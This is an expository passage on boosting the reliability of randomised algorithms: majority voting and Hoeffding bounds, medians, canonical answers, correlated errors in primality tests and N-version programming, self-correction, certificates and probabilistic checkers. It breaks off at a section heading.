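For larger votes, MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a convenient bound. If *S* is the sum of *k* independent random quantities, each between 0 and 1, then the chance that *S* exceeds its expected value by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*t*²/*k*), where exp(*x*) means *e*^*x*. Let *S* be the number of wrong answers in *k* runs, each of which is right with probability *p* greater than one half. The expected number of wrong answers is *k*(1 − *p*). The majority can be wrong only if *S* is at least *k*/2, which is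 *k*(*p* − 1/2) more than expected. Substituting this for *t* gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2*k*(*p* − 1/2)²).

For *p* = 2/3, the bound is exp(−*k*/18), which falls below 2^−100 at about 1,250 runs. An algorithm with one-sided error that missed a third of the time would need only 64 runs, because it fails only if every run misses. The bound is loose when there are few runs. At *p* = 0.9 and five runs, it allows an error of 20%, which is twice the error of a single run and over twenty times the true figure. It is still useful because it shrinks exponentially as runs are added.

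| Chance that one run is right | Error of one run | Error of a majority of five | Runs that guarantee an error below 2^−100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.86% | About 220 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 21% | About 1,250 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | About 3,470 |
| 0.51 | 49% | 48% | About 347,000 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 68% | No number is enough |

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin above one half, so halving the margin takes four times as many runs. For the box of ballots, where the margin is at least 0.1, drawing 231 ballots and returning each one before the next draw identifies the winner with an error probability below 1%, even if the box holds a billion ballots. Because the number of runs grows only with the inverse square of the margin, BPP would contain the same problems if its threshold were 0.51 instead of two-thirds. If the margin shrank exponentially as the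 input grew, the number of runs would grow exponentially. Even a fixed margin of one in a million takes about 35 trillion runs to reduce the error probability to 2^−100.

If the probability *p* that each run is right is below one half, majority voting on a yes-or-no question increases the error. At *p* = 0.4, a single run is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Adding runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong, by the same law that makes it more likely to be right when *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, voting makes no difference.

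When a question has more than two possible answers, repetition can work even if the algorithm is right less than half the time, as long as each wrong answer is less likely than the right one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one in a long enough vote. A program can also save runs by stopping once one answer has a large enough lead.

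All these figures assume independent runs, and *p* is a probability over the algorithm's coin flips for one input. Voting therefore cannot help on an input that the algorithm always gets wrong.

### The median of several estimates

A majority vote may be useless when the answers are numbers. Suppose a program samples the shelves of a library to estimate how many books are out of place, and the true number is 100. Five runs might give 101, 98, 400, 103 and 99. No two agree, so there is no majority. The average is about 160 because the estimate of 400 is so high, but the *median*, the middle value when the estimates are put in order, is 101.

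The median is reliable for almost the same reason that a majority is. Suppose the number of runs, *k*, is odd, and each run has probability *p* of giving an estimate within 10 books of the truth. If the median is more than 10 too high, so is every estimate above it, and more than half of the runs have missed. The same is true if the median is more than 10 too low. The chance of a bad median is therefore at most the chance that most runs miss, so Hoeffding's bound still applies. At *p* = 3/4, the bound is exp(−*k*/8), so 111 runs bring the chance of a bad median below one in a million.

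Taking the median of repeated runs makes an acceptable estimate more likely. If each run is likely to be within 10 books of the true count, the median is almost certain to be within 10, but the argument does not show that it will be within 5. Guaranteeing a narrower range takes a larger sample in each run.

### Choosing one answer when several are correct

Voting also fails when a question has many right answers. A hundred random searches for a large prime would almost surely return a hundred different primes, so the vote would be a tie. A pseudodeterministic algorithm avoids such ties because, with high probability, it returns the same correct answer, called the *canonical* answer, each time it runs on a given input.

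Gat and Goldwasser (2011) introduced the idea in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, using the name "Bellagio algorithm", after a casino in Las Vegas. One use they had in mind was for a group of people who need a shared cryptographic parameter but do not trust each other's random choices. Another was for BOINC, a system that distributes scientific computing to volunteers' machines. BOINC can catch a false result by sending the same job to several machines and accepting the answer only if they all agree, but this works only if honest machines return the same answer.

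One of their examples concerns polynomials, expressions built from variables by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The task is to find values of the variables that make a polynomial nonzero, though the polynomial may be hard to simplify. For example, (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*² equals 2*xy*. A program that picks *x* and *y* at random from 0 to 99 succeeds about 98% of the time, but its answer can change between runs, from 17 and 62 to 5 and 90, for instance.

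Gat and Goldwasser's method searches in a fixed order for the first pair (*x*, *y*) that makes the polynomial nonzero. It first sets *x* to 0 and checks whether the remaining polynomial is zero for every *y*. It is, so the method moves on to *x* = 1, which leaves 2*y*. This is not always zero, so the method keeps *x* = 1. It then tries *y* = 0, which gives zero, and *y* = 1, which gives 2. The answer is always *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, unless one of the checks gives a wrong result.

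Each check is a yes-or-no question with one right answer, and the program answers it by trying random values of *y*. The error is one-sided because a single non-zero value proves that the polynomial is not always zero. Repeating a check can therefore make it as reliable as needed. The chance that at least one check fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If there are 40 checks and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of error, the whole search has at most a 40-in-a-million chance of not returning the canonical answer.

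Gat and Goldwasser prove that a search problem has such an algorithm exactly when a deterministic procedure can solve it using the answers to yes-or-no questions in BPP. Given such a procedure, the method just described produces the algorithm, with repeated runs answering each question. Conversely, given the algorithm, one can ask whether the first binary digit of its canonical answer is 1, then the second, and so on. These questions are in BPP because each has one right answer, which the algorithm gives with high probability.

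Looking for the first answer in a fixed order is only practical if the search is short. Gat and Goldwasser considered finding a canonical prime the most compelling challenge. The best deterministic method known in 2011 took around √*n* steps to find a prime between *n* and 2*n*, which is too many for a number with hundreds of digits. Chen and colleagues later partly solved the problem. Quantum computers can also give different answers on different runs, because their measurements have random outcomes. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) identifies a wide class of search problems for which a quantum algorithm can efficiently return a canonical answer, including finding a marked item in an unsorted list.

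## Where repetition fails

A majority vote over repeated runs reliably reduces error only under three conditions:

1. On every single input, one run must be right more than half the time.
2. Each run must make fresh random choices.
3. The errors must be independent.

Once the input to a randomised algorithm is fixed, only its coin flips can make a run go wrong, so independent flips give independent errors. People and ordinary programs don't flip coins, so their errors are independent only if something else makes them so.

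Suppose that procedures A and B answer yes-or-no questions. A has a 10% chance of error on every question, independently on each run. B is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. If both answer 1,000 questions once, each makes about 100 mistakes. If both answer every question five times and the majority answer is used, A makes about 9 mistakes, but B still makes about 100 because it gives the same answer to a question every time.

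Agreement between runs is stronger evidence of a correct answer for A than for B, even though B is more consistent. Two runs of A agree on 82% of the questions, while two runs of B agree on all of them. When five runs agree, the answer is wrong about once in 59,000 cases for A and one time in ten for B.

Voting can also reduce the accuracy of a procedure that is right 90% of the time on average. Procedure C is always right on five questions out of six, but has only a 40% chance of being right on the sixth.

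| Procedure | One run | Majority of five | Very long vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance of error on every question | 90% | 99.1% | Nearly 100% |
| B: always wrong on one question in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C: right 40% of the time on one question in six | 90% | 88.6% | 83.3% |

A single test gives all three the same score. The first condition applies to each input separately, so a high average over many inputs does not show that it holds.

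### Primality tests with predictable bases

The Miller–Rabin primality test meets the conditions if it draws a fresh random base for each round. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, examined the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries and tried to build composite numbers that each library would accept as prime.

A program that always tests for primality with the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 will wrongly accept 3,215,031,751, which is 151 × 751 × 28,351, however often it repeats the test. Base 11 would prove the number composite. If the program chose four bases at random, the number would pass only about once in 256 runs.

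François Arnault's method produces such numbers for longer lists. It turns each base on the list into a condition on the remainders that the prime factors leave, then searches for primes that satisfy all the conditions. The method still works as the list grows, but the composite number gets larger. Albrecht and colleagues used this method and others to get the following results.

| Library | How it picked bases | How often their composite passed |
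|---|---|---|
| Cryptlib, LibTomMath, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL | In order from a fixed list of primes | Always |
| JSBN, for JavaScript | At random from the primes below 1,000 | Always |
| Mini-GMP | From the formula *x*² + *x* + 41, with *x* = 0, 1, 2, … | Always, up to 101 rounds |
| GNU GMP | With a random-number generator that restarted from the same state on every call | Always, up to 15 rounds |
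| Go, before version 1.8 | With a generator whose starting state depended only on the number under test | Always, up to 13 rounds |
| OpenSSL | At random, but with only two rounds for a number of 2,048 binary digits | 1 time in 16 |

JSBN picked a base at random from its list of 168 primes for each round but still accepted the composite as prime every time, because the composite passes the test with every base on the list.

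GMP's primality test drew from the full range of bases, and its documentation gave an error probability below 4^−*t* for *t* rounds. But its generator always restarted from the same state, so a given number was tested with the same bases on every run. For any composite, the chance that 15 random bases all wrongly indicate a prime is at most about one in a billion. Because GMP's bases were predictable, Albrecht and colleagues could search for a composite that passes the 15-round test on every run, and they found one with 1,024 bits after 33,885 hours of processor time.

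OpenSSL drew its bases properly but failed for a different reason. It chose the number of rounds from average-case estimates, like those of Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, which hold only for numbers drawn at random. For a random 2,048-bit number, two rounds keep the chance of error below 2^−80. But if *x* is odd and 2*x* + 1 and 4*x* + 1 are both prime, almost a quarter of all bases make the test accept the product (2*x* + 1)(4*x* + 1) as prime. For example, *x* = 99 gives 199 × 397. Such a product passes two rounds about one time in 16, so someone who keeps submitting them needs about 16 attempts on average to get one accepted.

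Two of the libraries, Botan and the C# version of Bouncy Castle, drew random bases and let the caller choose the number of rounds, and their error rates stayed within the 4^−*t* bound. Java, Crypto++ and later versions of Go add a second test, the Lucas test, which relies on different arithmetic. Albrecht and colleagues could not build a composite that was likely to pass both tests, and at the time nobody knew of one that passed the standard combination. Nobody has proved that none exists, and a heuristic argument suggests that infinitely many do. Several libraries changed their tests in response to Albrecht and colleagues' findings, but GMP did not. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson later proposed a simpler test whose guarantee covers every input, including numbers chosen by an attacker.

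### When separate people make the same mistake

In the early nineteenth century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Navigators relied on printed tables of logarithms and star positions, and to catch errors in them, supervisors often gave the same calculation to two computers and compared the results. In *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article about Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine, the science writer Dionysius Lardner called this the most certain check on errors of computation, and added that it is stronger still if the computers use different methods.

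He then described cases in which different human computers had made the same mistake. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the making of a vast set of French tables with nearly a hundred computers, had often seen three or more of them return the same wrong number. In a star catalogue, two computers working separately gave the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and a careful examiner missed the error. When the astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and redid the calculation, he at first got the same wrong figure.

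Some shared errors came from copying. Twenty sets of logarithm tables, printed in places from London to Florence and including one in Chinese characters, contained the same six errors. Lardner traced them to a book printed in Gouda in 1628. For those six numbers, twenty agreeing tables were no better evidence than one.

Lardner's article was partly advocacy. According to *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, Lardner championed the engines extravagantly and Babbage supplied most of the technical material. Lardner gave no figure for how often separate human computers made the same error, but he reported that 18 of the 19 errors found in one table of logarithms came from mistakes in carrying a digit from one column to the next. If most people slip at the same kind of step, two people who follow the same method will sometimes slip in the same place. A different method puts the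 difficult steps elsewhere. Nicely's comparison of the Pentium with an older processor worked for a similar reason, since the older chip did not have the faulty table.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers adopted the same idea for software in the 1970s under the name *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, and each fails on one input in a thousand, then two of three versions fail together on about three inputs in a million.

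Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work and were given a specification that had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed its own set of 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested on several million.

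Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

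Some of the shared failures came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that unrelated faults in different parts of the programs also sometimes made them fail on the same inputs.

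Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed with probability 0.0007 and a vote of three with probability 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the programs were small classroom exercises, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

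Knight and Leveson replied that voting depends on failures, whereas their critics had counted faults and never tested whether the failures were independent. They added that their students' programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. Better evidence came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, which also rejected independence and was reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. A stricter process might still reduce the overlap, but nobody in the dispute had measured that, and a couple of small applications cannot show how much overlap to expect elsewhere.

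Reliability is impractical to measure in the systems where it matters most. Aviation regulators require that a critical system fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and no test can run for that long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

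The cost of writing several versions used to limit N-version programming mainly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models can write programs cheaply. However, these versions can still fail on the same inputs.

### Randomising the question

Another remedy is to run the same program on random inputs and compute the answer to the original question from the outputs, which requires no second method or programmer. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed this method, which they called *self-correction*, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*.

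The simplest case is a *linear* function, one for which *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for all *x* and *y*. Multiplying by a fixed number is an example. Then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*, so an algorithm can compute the value at *x* from the values at two other points.

Let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 8, so *f*(5) = 7. Suppose a program *P* computes *f* correctly for every input from 0 to 7 except 5, for which it always returns 0. *P* is wrong on one input in eight, and running it a thousand times on 5 would return 0 every time. Self-correction can still find *f*(5).

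1. Pick a number *r* at random from 0 to 7.
2. Run *P* on 5 + *r* and on *r*, keeping only remainders after division by 8.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

If *r* is 2, then *P* returns 5 for the input 7 and 6 for the input 2. The difference is −1, which equals 7 modulo 8, so the answer is correct. The method fails only if *r* is 0 or 5, because it then runs *P* on the faulty input, so it is right for six of the eight choices of *r*.

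*Lecture 12*, a set of MIT course notes (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026), gives the general proof for a slightly different form of the method. Since *r* is equally likely to be any input, so is *x* + *r*, and each run of *P* therefore gets a bad input with probability 1/8. For any *x*, the chance that at least one of the two runs gets a bad input is at most 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, whether or not the runs are independent.

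Self-correction makes *P* less reliable on its good inputs. *P* is always right about *f*(1), for example, but the corrected version is wrong when *r* is 4 or 5. However, the corrected version has at least a three-quarters chance of being right on every input. Its errors now depend on the random choice of *r*, not just on the input, so the first condition holds and voting works. By Hoeffding's bound, 111 rounds with a fresh *r* each time reduce the chance of a wrong majority to below one in a million. If the program reused *r* = 2 in every round, it would always be wrong about *f*(3), since 3 + 2 is the faulty input.

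The guarantee requires *P* to be right on more than three-quarters of its inputs. A user can check this without knowing any of the answers in advance. One test checks whether *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*) for random *x* and *y*. According to Rubinfeld and Rawangwong's notes, if this fails for a share *δ* of pairs, and *δ* is below 2/9, then *P* agrees with some linear function on all but at most a share *δ* of the inputs. It could be the wrong linear function, since a program that computed 5*x* would pass every time. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test for this, which in the example checks whether adding 1 to a random input adds 3 to the output.

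A function *f* allows self-correction if it is *random self-reducible*, meaning that *f*(*x*) is easy to compute from the values of *f* at a few other points, each uniformly random on its own. Warmbrand's examples of such functions include multiplication of whole numbers, modular multiplication and exponentiation, and multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite number systems.

The corrector multiplies two numbers by splitting each into two random parts and adding the four partial products, with a small adjustment if the parts exceed the permitted range. If the multiplication program is wrong on at most one pair in 16, all four products are right with probability at least three-quarters. A pupil who always gets 7 × 8 wrong can use a simpler version of this method, subtracting 7 × 5 = 35 from 7 × 13 = 91 to get 56.

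The method extends beyond linear functions. If *f* is a quadratic polynomial, then

*f*(*x*) = 3*f*(*x* + *r*) − 3*f*(*x* + 2*r*) + *f*(*x* + 3*r*).

In arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 3, each of the three points is uniformly random if *r* is. There are now three chances to meet a bad input, so the program must be wrong on fewer than one input in six for a vote to work. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against arithmetic errors like the Pentium's.

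Many problems lack this structure. Knowing whether 221 + *r* is prime does not help decide whether 221 is prime, so shifting the input at random cannot repair a faulty primality program. The Miller–Rabin test keeps the number fixed and randomises the base instead, which works only because, for any composite number, most bases reveal that it is composite.

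## Checking an answer instead of repeating the work

Voting and self-correction both test an answer by running a procedure again. Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to find, and factorisation is the standard example. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes a meeting in 1903 at which the mathematician Frank Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1, a number that Marin Mersenne had thought prime more than two centuries earlier. Finding them had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". He convinced the audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by working out 2^67 − 1 on the board and then multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to get the same number.

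The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. The *RSA numbers* are products of two large secret primes, which a security company published in 1991 as a challenge. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu explained almost nothing about the method at first, but Hall (2026) points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone could confirm the result with one division. Later that month Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit RSA number with the AI model Claude. Weis (2026) lists both 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Both checks work regardless of how the factors were found.

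Division can be checked similarly, by multiplying the quotient by the divisor. The flawed Pentium's quotient for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 began 1.33373. Multiplying that by 3,145,727 gives about 4,195,550, which is 285 too small. The first six digits of the correct quotient, 1.33382, give about 4,195,834, which is 1 too small.

### Generating and checking

A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer without having to find it. Suppose a procedure gives a right answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. A program that generates answers until the checker accepts one can never return a wrong answer.

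The program always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* that attempt fails and the program starts again. The average number of attempts, *E*, is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the program needs ten on average, and the chance that it needs more than 44 is below 1%. This method works for any *p* above zero, whereas majority voting on a yes-or-no question needs a procedure that is right more than half the time.

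*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) shows that a fast deterministic checker turns a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas one, because the program can rerun the algorithm until the checker accepts an answer. If the algorithm is right at least three-quarters of the time, the program needs at most 4/3 attempts on average, so guaranteeing a correct answer adds little time.

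The average of 1/*p* attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, but the correctness of the output doesn't depend on this assumption. Procedure B in the previous section always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten. With a perfect checker, it would answer the other nine correctly and loop forever on the tenth, so the systematic error would leave a question unanswered instead of producing a wrong answer. A well-designed program avoids the endless loop by giving up after a set number of attempts and reporting "don't know".

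### Certificates

Dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number shows that Lu's number is a factor, but not that it is prime. Some answers need extra evidence to be easy to check. Computer scientists call this evidence a *certificate* or *witness*. When the Miller–Rabin test shows that a number is composite, the base it used is a certificate. For example, 137 is a certificate that 221 is composite. The test gives no certificate for a number that passes.

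Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. It consists of a base *x*, the prime factors of *p* − 1, and a certificate for each of those factors. The checker confirms that the factors multiply to *p* − 1, that *x*^(*p* − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, and that *x*^((*p* − 1)/*q*) leaves some other remainder for every prime factor *q*. Pratt's certificate for 47 relies on certificates for 23, 11 and 5:

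| Prime *p* | Base *x* | *p* − 1 | Power *p* − 1 leaves | Smaller powers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | 1 | 5^23 leaves 46, 5^2 leaves 25 |
| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | 1 | 5^11 leaves 22, 5^2 leaves 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 1 | 2^5 leaves 10, 2^2 leaves 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 2^2 leaves 4 |

This proves that 47 is prime. The remainders of 5, 5^2, 5^3 and so on after division by 47 form a cycle that restarts each time a power leaves 1. Since 5^46 leaves 1, the cycle's length divides 46, so it is 1, 2, 23 or 46. Neither 5^2 nor 5^23 leaves 1, so the length is 46. The cycle therefore contains 46 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 46. If one of them shared a factor greater than 1 with 47, every later remainder would share it too, and the cycle could never return to 1. So no number from 2 to 46 divides 47.

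Pratt proved that the whole certificate, written as a formal proof, has at most 4 log₂ *p* lines. For a prime with 1,024 binary digits, this is at most 4,096 lines, and checking them takes at most about 6.3 million multiplications. Producing the certificate can take far longer, because it requires the prime factors of *p* − 1. Pratt compares preparing such evidence to a salesman working overtime on a short sales pitch, which is worthwhile when there are many customers.

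A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a certificate that can be used to check it. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. Instead of just answering yes or no, a certifying program returns either a seating plan or a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring must alternate between tables, so the last and the first would have to share one, although they are enemies. To find the plan or the ring, the program seats one guest, puts that guest's enemies at the other table, and continues this way. If two enemies end up at the same table, it traces back the chain of guests that determined each of their seats and finds an odd ring in the two chains.

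Anyone can check the plan or the ring directly. As McConnell and colleagues stress, the host only needs to understand why an odd ring makes a seating impossible. They don't need to know the theorem that either a plan or an odd ring always exists.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after a fault in its program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. According to Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the fault came to light only after years of intensive use. Ordinary testing needs inputs with known answers, but a certifying program can be tested on every input it receives. The extra running time is often negligible, but for the drawing problem, certification makes the program two to ten times slower.

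### Checking with random choices

A checker can also make random choices. The standard example is Freivalds' 1977 test for checking the product of two *matrices*, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of *A* and *B* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), the top left entry is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The full product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12).

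Suppose a program returns a matrix *C* with rows (4, 6) and (11, 12), which has one wrong entry, and we check it with Freivalds' test.

1. Pick a random list *x* of zeros and ones, one for each column. Suppose it is (1, 1).
2. Multiply *B* by *x*. The rows of *B* give 2 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4.
3. Multiply *A* by the result. This gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 22.
4. Multiply *C* by *x*, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 and 11 + 12 = 23.
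5. Accept *C* if the results of steps 3 and 4 are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Here 22 and 23 differ, so the test rejects *C*. With *x* = (0, 1), both calculations would give 6 and 12, and the test would accept it. Of the four possible lists, the test catches the error with (1, 0) and (1, 1) and misses it with (0, 0) and (0, 1).

The test always accepts a correct product, since multiplying *x* by *B* and then by *A* is the same as multiplying it by *AB*. It accepts a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in some row, and fix every digit of *x* except the one for that entry's column. Changing this last digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Errors in other rows cannot make the test less likely to reject *C*.

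Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries needs *n* of them. Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes at most 3*n*² multiplications. In the 2 × 2 example, the test takes 12 multiplications and the school method takes only 8. For *n* = 1,000, the test takes 3 million and the school method takes a billion. Twenty trials with fresh lists take 60 million multiplications, and the probability that a wrong product passes all of them is at most about one in a million.

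This bound is a probability over the checker's coin flips, and it holds for every wrong product. If the checker always used the list (1, 1), it would compare only the row totals, and would accept the wrong product with rows (4, 6) and (11, 11) every time. Because the checker can err, combining it with a fallible generator gives a Monte Carlo algorithm, not a Las Vegas one, though its error probability can be made tiny with little extra computation.

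### Checking a program through its own answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced *program checkers* in 1989. A checker takes a program *P*, an input and *P*'s answer, and decides, without a certificate, whether to accept the answer. It may run *P* on other inputs. The checker must, with high probability, accept if *P* is correct on every input and reject if *P*'s answer on the given input is wrong.

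For example, suppose *P* decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points, and reports that networks *G* and *H* are different. The checker flips a coin to choose *G* or *H*, relabels the points of the chosen network at random, and runs *P* on *G* and the relabelled copy. *P* should report "same" if the coin chose *G*, and "different" if it chose *H*.

If *P* wrongly reported that *G* and *H* were different, the relabelled copy gives no information about which one the coin chose, so *P*'s answer matches the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh random choices miss the error about once in a million times. If *P* had reported that *G* and *H* were the same, the checker would use further runs of *P* to match up their points one by one, then check the match directly.

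If *P* is right about *G* and *H* but wrong about some of the relabelled copies, the definition allows the checker to either accept or reject. Mori and Itoh note that a program checker verifies only the output on the specified input. Accepting one answer therefore gives no information about the next. A rejection shows that *P* is faulty somewhere, but perhaps not on the input in question.

McConnell and colleagues see two main differences between these checkers and their own approach. Blum and Kannan mostly check programs in their standard form, without requiring extra evidence from them. They also allow the checker to be complicated and assume it is correct, whereas McConnell and colleagues insist on checkers simple enough to make that assumption plausible.

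### Problems with no fast checker

For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers is known to be easy to check. One example is whether any route under 1,000 kilometres visits every town on a list. If the answer is yes, the route itself is a certificate. If it is no, nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every list. In 1975 Pratt called the conjecture that no such kind of proof exists "plausible and moderately popular". Primes interested him partly because there are short proofs both that a number is prime and that it is not.

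In other cases a certificate exists but takes longer to produce than the answer. A *minimum cut* is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal splits a network in two. Adding up the capacity of a proposed cut is easy, but the checker must also establish that no smaller cut exists. If the links were pipes, a flow between two points that equalled the capacity of a cut separating them would prove that no smaller cut separates them. Lecture slides from MIT note that no fast check was known for minimum cuts. When the slides were written, computing such flows took too long to be a useful check on a fast randomised algorithm.

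McConnell and colleagues give an artificial example of an answer that is almost certainly right but that no one can confirm. An algorithm receives ten computer programs and flips a coin for each to guess whether it will ever stop. The output counts as correct if at least one guess is right. All ten are wrong with probability 1/2^10, so the algorithm succeeds about 99.9% of the time. No general method can decide whether a program stops, and McConnell and colleagues see no way to check the output or raise the probability of success.

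Cryptography offers a partial way round these limits. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. These certificates give a weaker guarantee than Pratt's because false ones may exist, although finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A fallible checker accepts wrong answers at some rate *a* and rejects right ones at some rate *r*. Suppose the program applies *t* checks to each attempt, returns the answer only if all of them accept, and otherwise tries again. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) study the resources such checks require when a language model does the work, and derive the exact probability that an accepted answer is wrong.

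An attempt is right and passes every check with probability *p*(1 − *r*)^*t*. It is wrong and passes every check with probability (1 − *p*)*a*^*t*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the *odds* of error among accepted answers, meaning the number of wrong ones for each right one:

odds of error = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*a*/(1 − *r*))^*t*.

Each check that an answer passes therefore multiplies the odds that it is wrong by *a*/(1 − *r*). The checks help only if this ratio is below 1, meaning the checker accepts wrong answers less often than right ones. If *a* is zero, one check removes all error, even if the checker also rejects nine right answers in ten, though the search then takes ten times as long.

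Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. The odds of error start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each check the answer passes multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The third column of the table gives the resulting error. The last column shows what happens if the checker accepts the same 10% of wrong answers every time.

| Checks per attempt | Average attempts, independent checks | Wrong among accepted, independent checks | Wrong among accepted, shared blind spot |
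|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.39% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.05% | 4.7% |

When the checks share a blind spot, adding more of them makes the result worse, because wrong answers in the blind spot pass every check while each extra check rejects another fifth of the right answers. The formula fails because it assumes that checks of the same answer make mistakes independently and that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Zhao and colleagues give a more general version that drops these assumptions and uses the measured rates at which right and wrong answers pass the whole set of checks.

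*Casting out nines*, a traditional check on multiplication, misses some errors. It adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. For 47 × 58 = 2,726, the factors reduce to 2 and 4, whose product is 8, and 2,726 also reduces to 8. But so does 2,762, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum, and the check accepts this wrong answer however often someone repeats it.

The final digit is in effect the remainder after division by 9. McConnell and colleagues describe a version that divides by a randomly chosen prime instead, as Alice did when comparing her string with Bob's. The difference between 2,762 and 2,726 is 36, so the check would miss this error only if the prime were 2 or 3.

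The odds that an accepted answer is right also depend on how often the generator is right, as they did for random numbers that pass a primality test. Retrying until an answer passes is therefore risky when right answers are rare, because the checker may accept one of the many wrong answers before a right one appears.

### Trusting the checker and the specification

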